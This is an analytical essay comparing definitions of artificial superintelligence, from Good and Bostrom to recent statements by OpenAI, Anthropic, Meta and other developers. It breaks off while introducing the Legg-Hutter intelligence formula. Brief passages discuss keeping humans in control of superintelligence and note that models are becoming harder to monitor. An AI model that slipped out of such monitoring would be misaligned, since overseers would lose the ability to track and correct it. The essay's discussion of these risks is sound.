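# Is artificial superintelligence a well-defined goal, and what would count as reaching it?

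## What superintelligence means and when a goal counts as well defined

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems and negotiating contracts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding, requiring only a system about as capable as a human across most such tasks. For decades, superintelligence was a subject for statisticians, philosophers and science fiction writers. Several AI companies now say they intend to build it, and in September 2026 the term entered American politics. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) explained President Trump's use of it as a new name for AI in general, a far broader meaning than the original because it includes even simple systems such as spam filters.

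Anyone who sets out to build something should be able to say what would count as having built it. Whether that is possible for superintelligence depends partly on what the word means and partly on what makes a goal well defined.

### From Good to Bostrom

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he used "ultraintelligent" for a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

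Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one activity, designing machines. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at it would set off the same sequence even if it wrote poetry badly. His definition therefore requires much more than is necessary for his argument, and someone who cares mainly about the explosion could use a much shorter list of tasks.

Good also predicted that people would, more likely than not, build such a machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. They didn't. A loose definition is enough to judge a clear case like this, but it becomes a problem when systems come close to meeting it.

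Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's definition and made superhuman intellect the essence of the "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave "superintelligence" its present sense. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he did not regard them as intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

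Bostrom later changed his wording. In a piece for Edge, he wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the definition people now quote most, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He offered it "tentatively", as the full passage in *AI as IA* (2025) shows. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) used a different definition from the same book, one that requires superiority over the best current minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and noted that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

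These definitions set different standards. The 1998 version compares the machine with the "best human brains", while the 2014 version says only "humans", which could mean Nobel laureates or the median adult. "Every significant" domain is a stricter requirement than "virtually all", which is stricter than "many". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Good's definition literally, so the machine must far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, and one shortfall disqualifies it. By contrast, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) includes a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that beats a human in 17 domains out of 20. The diagram also shows a "savant", a system that excels in only one or a few domains, as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor does. This savant is ahead in two. No experiment could determine what to call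 a system that is ahead in ten, because the definition doesn't cover that case.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a deeper complaint that Bostrom never discusses at length what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it. This seems a fair criticism of the book but only a weak one of the 2014 definition, which is based on cognitive performance. One can compare performance task by task without a theory of intelligence, provided somebody has chosen the tasks.

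### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguished three forms a superintelligence might take, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) repeats his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

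*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It illustrates why the form matters with the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would, because the task doesn't divide well and communication adds overhead. Quality is harder to picture, since it is assumed to cover work that humans can't do in practice. The usual analogy is the gap between people and other animals.

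Bostrom held that any form of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology for the others, so all would end up able to do the same things. Wilks found this odd. He argued that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks they are intelligent, and that AI had improved through better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processors alone. The calculator is a weak example because it cannot do *all* that a human intellect can do. His doubt that one form could develop the others is stronger. A mind like ours running a thousand times faster would have a thousand times as long to think about how to build a better mind. That would surely help, but whether it would succeed depends on how hard the problem is, which we can only guess.

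The discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* also raises a puzzle about quality superintelligence. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. So in principle humans can already solve every problem that a computer can, only much more slowly, and quality superintelligence might just be a matter of speed. The phrase "in practice" avoids this problem, because a person can't in practice do a calculation that would take them a billion years. But then what counts as superhuman depends on how much time the humans get, which the definition doesn't specify.

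The collective form also broadens Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded the scientific community because it wasn't an intellect. Under his 2014 account, a well-organised group of intellects counts if it is far enough ahead of everything that exists now. A developer who promised "superintelligence" could therefore deliver either one very fast mind or a million ordinary, well-organised ones.

### Where AGI stops and superintelligence starts

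Authors draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons why "human level" is a poor marker. First, people vary widely in their ability at any kind of work, so there is no single human level. Second, ability has many dimensions, so an AI system will be far above people on some tasks while still below them on others. Many writers call this uneven profile "jagged".

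The chapter instead defines four levels. A "human-competitive" system performs at the average human level, an "expert-competitive" one does most tasks as well as an expert, "full" AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and superintelligence outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. No human being reaches even the level of full AGI. Matching it would take a large group of top experts, so it is not far short of what Bostrom meant by superintelligence in 1998.

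*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and removes the line altogether. A person can master only a few domains, so a truly general AI would already be superhuman, and AGI and superintelligence would be the same thing. The paper even contains the claim, which it admits is "somewhat controversial", that the AI of 2020 was smarter than any human on average across all possible problems. That seems less a discovery about AI in 2020 than a demonstration of how much one can get out of the words "all possible problems". (The Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical measure of intelligence, also averages over a vast range of tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones.)

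*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) finds that writers use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. A Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives a more useful picture by treating machine intelligence as a continuum. Human-level AGI is at one point on it, ASI is further along, where a system is more capable than large organisations of humans, and a theoretical ideal called Universal AI is at the end. On this view, AGI and ASI differ as a town differs from a city, in that the difference is real but there is no exact point where one becomes the other.

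### Three capabilities, modest and unlimited

Recent descriptions of superintelligence tend to mention general knowledge, persistent operation and scalable intelligence. Each capability has a modest reading and an unlimited one, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

General knowledge can mean the ability to do useful work in most fields, or it can mean knowing everything. Persistent operation can mean working unsupervised for a long stretch, say several weeks, or it can mean never stopping. Scalable intelligence can mean that a system does better with more computing power, time or money, at least over some range, or that it keeps improving without limit as these increase.

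The unlimited readings of superintelligence conflict with physics if they require computing power to grow exponentially for ever. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that it cannot. Physics limits how much information a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold, and nobody can expand into space faster than light, so the volume within reach after a time *t* grows at most in proportion to *t*³. Anything that keeps doubling at a fixed interval eventually overtakes *t*³, so the doubling must end, barring new physics. This argument doesn't rule out slower growth that continues for ever, which is a weaker sense of "no ceiling". Genewein and colleagues caution that even if progress continues far past the human level, ASI will not be omnipotent, and nobody can be certain that it would cure ageing.

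The modest readings have the opposite weakness, because they can be met by a system that nobody would call superintelligent. A customer-service system would have all three capabilities if it answered questions on hundreds of subjects, ran all month unattended and gave better answers when the company paid for more servers. The "super" has to come from a comparison with people, and none of the three capabilities, read modestly, includes one.

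### Four tests of a goal

People who call superintelligence "ill-defined" may mean any of several complaints, so it helps to keep four tests apart.

A goal must not contradict itself. A head teacher who wants every pupil to score above the class average has set a goal that fails here. The wording is exact and anyone can check the marks, but if every score were above the average, the average would be above itself. (Nobody will ever attain this goal, of course. The fault is in the wording, though, and better teaching won't help.)

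A well-defined goal must also settle which cases count. Suppose a couple want to live "close to the sea". The goal isn't contradictory, plenty of houses are for sale, and a map shows how far each one is from the sea, to the nearest metre. Even with all the facts, they can disagree about whether a house four kilometres inland counts, because they haven't decided how close is close enough.

For a goal to be well defined, somebody must also be able to check whether it has been reached. Suppose a hiker wants to stand on a square metre of moorland where no person has ever stood. She may be standing on one now, but nobody kept a record, so no one will ever know whether she has succeeded.

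Last, the goal must be attainable. Running a marathon in under an hour is a clear goal, and it can be checked with a stopwatch. But a runner would have to average more than 42 kilometres an hour, which is faster than the average speed of the men's world record for 100 metres.

Each failure has a different remedy. Someone has to drop part of a contradictory goal, but an unsettled goal only needs a choice, and an uncheckable goal needs a better way to tell whether it has been reached. Whether a goal can be reached is a question of evidence and has little to do with how well it is defined. Running a marathon in one hour is a well-defined goal even if no one can do it. People confuse attainability with definition when they call superintelligence meaningless but really believe it won't happen, or when they argue that it must be a clear goal because progress towards it is fast.

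### Thresholds and directions

A goal can also set a direction without setting a threshold, meaning a point on a scale that a system has either passed or not. A direction only lets us judge which of two systems is further along. Engineers, for example, have spent a century making aircraft safer without ever agreeing on the accident rate at which flying becomes "safe".

"More capable than the last system, on more tasks" is a direction of this kind, and a laboratory can organise years of work around it. But to claim that it has reached superintelligence, the laboratory also needs a threshold.

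A direction also has definitional problems. If one system is better at law and chemistry and another is better at translation, someone has to decide how much each task matters before we can tell which system is further along. Defining a direction therefore requires a set of tasks with weights, though it doesn't require a margin of superiority or even a comparison with humans.

An exact threshold is not necessarily useful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded it. Officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, while the controls grew less and less effective. The institute recommends asking first what a definition is for, since people may want one to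 build a technology, study its effects or regulate it. A lab choosing its next experiment can work with a general direction, but a legislator who wants to ban something or an investor whose contract pays out on success needs a clear threshold.

### What any definition has to answer

To turn the word into a threshold, someone has to answer five questions.

1. Which tasks? Good wanted all intellectual activities, and Bostrom's versions range from "every significant" domain to "many very general" ones.
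2. Compared with whom? The candidates so far include the cleverest person alive, humans in general and large organisations.
3. By what margin? The definitions offer "far", "much", "greatly" and "vastly", and none gives a number.
4. With what resources? *Superintelligence Reading Group* separates a machine that does a task as well as a human at any price from one that does it at the price of a human. Time raises the same issue, for the machine and for the people it competes with.
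5. How reliably? Good's machine "can" surpass us, and a system that succeeds once in ten attempts arguably can.

The answers depend on one another. Suppose the system that succeeds once in ten attempts can recognise a correct answer, and that its attempts are independent. Given fifty attempts, it will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Whether it counts as hopeless or nearly perfect at the task therefore depends on whether someone will pay for the extra attempts.

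## What AI developers say they are trying to build

No large AI developer answers all five questions. Anthropic comes closest, but it calls its goal "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence. The others mostly use "superintelligence" in essays, on earnings calls and in posts on X, where they don't have to define it. Their wording also changes, sometimes within months, so the date of each statement matters.

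### OpenAI

OpenAI's official mission concerns AGI, which its Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (The Next Web covered the then-new Charter in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018). This definition is better than it looks because it names the tasks (work that people pay for), sets a rough proportion, and requires autonomy, which excludes a system that needs constant supervision. It doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, or whether to count work by jobs, hours or wages. A system that could do every office job but no plumbing might meet the definition by one of these measures and fail by another.

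OpenAI later shortened this definition in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The shorter version omits autonomy, economically valuable work and the word "most". Someone could test the earlier definition by going through a list of occupations and checking which ones a machine can do. It is much less clear what they would check to find out whether a machine is "generally smarter".

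Superintelligence entered OpenAI's public plans as something beyond AGI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes it as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". That definition has every gap in the definition of AGI, and it also leaves unclear how much more capable "dramatically" means. The same page more concretely forecasts that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. OpenAI didn't offer this as a definition, but it would have made a decent one. Google DeepMind's researchers later chose a similar comparison, with large organisations. *Governance of superintelligence* also calls for an international agency to inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, but gives no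 figure for that threshold.

Altman went further in "Reflections", a personal blog post that VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) dates to 5 January. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He didn't define that sense, but he said superintelligence would speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can manage alone and so make everyone richer. This doesn't work well as a definition, because many specialised tools, none of them superintelligent, might also speed up science a great deal, while a superintelligent system might speed it up very little if drug approval remained slow.

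The only hard number in OpenAI's definitions of AGI over the years is a profit threshold. According to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft jointly defined AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. An accountant could more or less check this, but it has little to do with intelligence. Alphabet, for example, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, largely by selling advertisements. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but their announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use.

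OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) again discussed superintelligence without defining it. It did describe progress in a measurable way, by how long a task would take a person. In software engineering, AI had gone from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to handle tasks of days or weeks soon. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. A system presumably becomes superintelligent somewhere between a week and several centuries on this scale, but OpenAI didn't say where.

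A month later Altman wrote, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years. This forecast is hard to assess because he hasn't described what he is predicting. If OpenAI releases an extremely good system in 2035, Altman and a sceptic could agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether he was right.

OpenAI defined superintelligence in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reported the definition as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. The condition that humans have AI help makes the standard much harder to meet, because their performance improves whenever the AI does. Goldman's Fortune article, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), omits that condition and describes superintelligence as the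 point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, also titled *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), refers to moving "toward superintelligence" but doesn't define it.

Even the full definition doesn't name the tasks. It also omits persistence and scaling, which OpenAI discusses elsewhere (Altman has claimed, for example, that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it). OpenAI also didn't settle on superintelligence as its aim. Less than three weeks later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated the mission as making sure AGI benefits all of humanity, and gave the goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. The document presents superintelligence mainly as something that a handful of companies might use to hold power over everyone else.

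The same document dropped a promise from the Charter. OpenAI had committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Substack essay *Their principles* notes the omission and argues that OpenAI has downgraded AGI to a footnote. That seems too strong, since AGI is still in the mission statement. But the omission matters here because the promise was the only place where OpenAI had tied its own conduct to its definition of AGI. To keep the promise, someone at the company would eventually have had to decide what "close to building AGI" meant.

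In another statement from 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki listed three aims: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* adds that OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant portion of its research by March 2028. "A significant portion" is vague, but the forecast includes a date and a particular kind of work, which is more than OpenAI has ever specified for superintelligence.

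### From a goal to a limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI began to argue that superintelligence needs an upper limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In an X post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

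A direction isn't enough for a limit, which needs a threshold. The yardstick OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text piece by piece and, before each new piece, gives a probability to everything that might come next. If the piece that does come next had probability *p*ᵢ, and there are *N* pieces, then

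perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

If a model gives a probability of one in ten to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 10, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The minimum is 1, for a model that is certain of every next piece and always right, but no model can reach it on ordinary writing because writers aren't that predictable.

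Perplexity is precise enough to set a threshold, as long as everyone uses the same text and splits it into pieces the same way. It is weaker as a way to compare AI with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at the same guessing game than even quite small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed us years ago, with systems that nobody considered superintelligent. To turn a perplexity score into "how smart relative to people", we would need to establish which scores go with which abilities. That may be possible, but the definition of superintelligence would then depend mostly on the "other evaluations".

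The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that it contains no number and that limits which can always rise don't rule much out. But it does include a condition that a developer could fail even if nobody ever agrees what superintelligence is. OpenAI says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing, and it admits that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

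### Anthropic

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest description by any developer of what it is trying to build. He found the term AGI imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, so he wrote about "powerful AI" and listed its properties.

Amodei sums up the AI he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could use all the tools available to a person working at a computer, including video, a keyboard and the internet, and could operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. It would complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks independently, as a good employee would, asking for clarification when needed. The computers used to train it could run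 millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together.

The essay describes all three capabilities, mostly in their modest senses. The system's general knowledge covers "most relevant fields" rather than everything. It can persist at a task for weeks, though it may come back with questions. Scaling means running more copies at higher speed. In Bostrom's terms this is a collective superintelligence made of fast minds, and it doesn't require any single copy to become more intelligent when given more computing power. Much of the essay is about what would limit the system, such as experiments that can't be sped up, missing data and laws that restrict what anyone may do.

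In autumn 2026, Reuters reported on a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The draft describes powerful AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", works with other AI systems, controls laboratory equipment and robots, and runs for weeks with little or no human intervention. Most of this is familiar from Amodei's 2024 essay, but the draft goes further. It replaces "most relevant fields" with "nearly all cognitive domains", which would include tax law and speech therapy as well as the sciences. It also describes a system that hardly needs people, whereas the essay compared AI to an employee who asks for clarification. The draft's description is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, except that it doesn't require AI to exceed humans by a large margin.

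Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in late October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, scaling has also taken on a stronger meaning, because more resources would now produce better minds rather than more copies of the same one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI can't yet improve itself in this way, and that Anthropic warns investors new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

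American law makes companies liable for materially false statements in their prospectuses, but a company can hardly be held liable for the exact meaning of a technology it describes only as being on the horizon. Prospectuses may therefore be less useful for finding definitions than that liability would suggest. OpenAI's prospectus isn't yet available for comparison because the company submitted it confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported.

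### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg published a letter called "Personal Superintelligence" on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own, to help them pursue their goals, make things, be better friends and become who they want to be. He said others in the industry instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work. He didn't define the term in the letter, but on an earnings call the same day he defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", as quoted by Outlook India.

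Taken literally, Zuckerberg's definition of superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every way is the strictest standard any developer has set. A system that could cure cancer but was worse than people at recognizing when a friend was upset would not qualify. Yet most of what he promised in the letter, such as help with personal projects from glasses that can see what the wearer sees, would require only a very good assistant, which would fall far short of that standard.

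Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, announced on X on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) explains the term as AI that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field, which is a little looser than Zuckerberg's version. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang's argument that models no longer lack the intelligence to greatly surpass humanity in every field, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

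Wang based this largely on mathematics. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of its model Claude. Wang thought the hypothesis might be the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has ever devised. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports that Wang called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. But Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Outlook India reports that the hypothesis remains unsolved and describes a more limited achievement, in which an unreleased Claude model improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

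Even if the proof is correct, Wang's conclusion depends on intelligence being a single quantity, so that a system with enough of it for the hardest problem has enough for everything else. Uneven abilities are evidence against this. OpenAI said in 2025 that its systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but still had serious weaknesses. Wang attributes such weaknesses to missing know-how and clumsy connections to the outside world rather than to a lack of intelligence. That may well be true, but under Zuckerberg's definition a system has to surpass people, so one that would do so only with the right experience does not yet qualify.

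Wang also imagined a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and doubted that humanity could stay in control of it. The figure is a warning rather than a target, and it is unclear what measure of intelligence or capability would be multiplied by a thousand.

### Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Microsoft is the only one of these companies to cite the vagueness of superintelligence as one reason to reject the usual goal. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that his team was not building "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence". He wanted systems that work on particular problems, tend to be domain-specific and stay within limits, rather than an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. His examples were an AI companion for everyone, expert-level medical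 diagnosis and plentiful clean energy.

So Suleyman gave up generality, persistence and unlimited scaling, at least in their stronger forms, but still called the goal superintelligence. The narrower goal is easier to check, since one can compare a diagnostic system with doctors on the same cases. It is less clear whether it still counts as superintelligence. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* called a system that excels in one domain a savant.

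Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, put the word in its name. Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. In their announcement, they promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but didn't say what that would look like. Sutskever came closer to describing it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, likening it to an extremely gifted and eager fifteen-year-old who knows rather little at first but can learn any job.

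In Sutskever's description, general knowledge means being able to learn fields such as medicine and law at work, so the system doesn't have to know them when it is finished. Acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use, without a new training run, is called continual learning, and it is central to this goal. On its first day, the finished system would do badly in an exam that an ordinary graduate can pass, so examiners would have to measure how quickly it learns or test it again after a few years.

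Elon Musk's company xAI says its mission is to understand the universe, a goal that nobody will be able to declare complete. Musk talks about superintelligence through forecasts. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. The new dates were a year or two later than the old ones. But the first prediction never clearly failed, because nobody had agreed what being smarter than any single human would involve, and its defenders could point to some exam on which a model had beaten everybody.

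### SoftBank and Alibaba

In October 2023 Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity put together. The following June he told shareholders that AGI would be up to ten times smarter than a human, and that ASI, which he expected within about a decade, would be 10,000 times smarter. Taken literally, his first figure for AGI is several billion times his second.

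Perhaps "10,000 times smarter" shouldn't be taken literally, because intelligence has no scale with a natural zero and a unit, as weight does. IQ scores only rank people against one another, so someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C. Without such a scale, "10,000 times smarter" means little more than "a lot smarter". OpenAI's proposal to limit how smart AI gets relative to people has the same problem, unless the limit is a list of tasks or a score on a particular test.

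Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. In September he told Alibaba's annual cloud-computing conference that AGI was a starting point and that the ultimate goal was ASI, which could improve itself and surpass humans. He described three stages on the way to ASI: AI first learns from what people have written, then assists them by using tools and acting on its own, and finally learns directly from the physical world and improves itself. His description of the last stage is an unusually clear statement of scalable intelligence, but he didn't say which humans the system would surpass, or at which tasks.

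### The definitions side by side

The table gives each developer's own description of its most ambitious stated goal. "Empty" means that the description doesn't settle the point, though the company may have discussed it elsewhere.

| Developer | Tasks | Comparison group | Persistence | Scaling | Finishing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Empty | The smartest humans, with AI to help them | Empty | Empty | Empty |
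| Anthropic, "powerful AI" (2024 and 2026) | Nearly all cognitive domains | Top human experts | Weeks, with little or no human intervention | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Empty |
| Meta (2025) | All ("every way") | Humans, unspecified | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Microsoft (2025) | Particular problems, mostly within one domain | Empty | Rejects a high degree of autonomy | Rejects an unlimited system | Empty |
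| Safe Superintelligence (2024 and 2025) | Any job, once learned | Empty | Keeps learning at work | Empty | Empty |
| xAI (2024 and 2026) | Empty | Any single human, then all humans together | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| SoftBank (2024) | Empty | Humans, unspecified | Empty | Empty | 10,000 times smarter, with no unit |
| Alibaba (2025) | Empty | Humans, unspecified | Acts on its own, for an unstated time | Improves itself | Empty |

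Only Anthropic asks for generality, persistence and scaling in one description. OpenAI has expressed an interest in each, but across several documents and never as conditions that a system must meet together. Safe Superintelligence combines generality with a kind of persistence, and Alibaba wants persistence and scaling. Microsoft deliberately asks for restricted versions of these capabilities. Meta's definition covers every task but doesn't specify how long the system can work or what it could do with more resources. In their public statements, xAI and SoftBank compare their goal with human intelligence and don't specify anything further.

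Only SoftBank has an entry in the last column, and it is a number that nobody can measure. None of the eight has published a test for superintelligence with a passing score, so any of them could announce success whenever it chose, and the other seven could disagree without contradicting anything they have written.

### Research aim or marketing?

One explanation for the empty column is that superintelligence is mainly a selling point. The word gives investors a reason to pay for data centres that today's products can't justify, and it helps with recruitment. It may also help in politics. Goldman reports that critics of OpenAI's April 2026 paper saw its policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". VentureBeat put "massive hype" in its headline about "Reflections". The timing of that post invites suspicion, because Altman declared AGI more or less solved and moved to a grander goal in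 the same post, without having shown anyone an AGI.

Developers' warnings don't settle the matter either, because saying a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Reuters, in the article The Straits Times carried, that AI differs from earlier technologies because the companies building it call it both world-changing and dangerous. Some of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are also standard legal disclosures. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public.

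The other explanation is that the developers mean it and don't know exactly what they will find. There is fairly good evidence for this. Sutskever's company set out to build superintelligence with no other product to sell, which would be odd if the term were only a slogan, although its valuation of about $32 billion by April 2025 suggests that the term also appealed to investors. The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control superintelligent systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to then. But OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to that share.

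The companies' plans for what to do next seem more informative than their terminology. OpenAI has set a date by which it wants AI to do a significant portion of its research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's whole business as depending on AI that builds better AI. These are funded research programmes that would look the same if nobody had ever used the word "superintelligence". They are also much narrower than the definitions in the table, since both companies are first trying to build a machine that designs better machines, which is roughly what Good's intelligence explosion needed.

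This suggests that the two explanations are less opposed than they sound. The developers have a direction and are spending enormous sums to pursue it. The marketing is mostly in talking as if they had also defined an endpoint, as Altman did when he called his company "almost certain" to build something he hadn't described.

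## Which tasks and which knowledge a general system must cover

Anyone who claims that a machine outperforms people at "virtually all" cognitive tasks needs a task set, which is a collection of weighted tasks. No developer's definition of superintelligence includes one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Navigating a cave by echo, as bats do, falls within the widest scope but outside the two limited to human abilities. The widest scope is attractive because nobody has to decide what is important or study what people can do. Theorists have also worked it out in the most detail.

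### All computable tasks

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned this sentence into a formula, which other researchers call the Legg-Hutter score.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and guesses differently. Chess, a chemistry exam and a year of running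 a warehouse all fit the same scheme, as long as a computer could simulate them and someone assigns rewards.

For an agent π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

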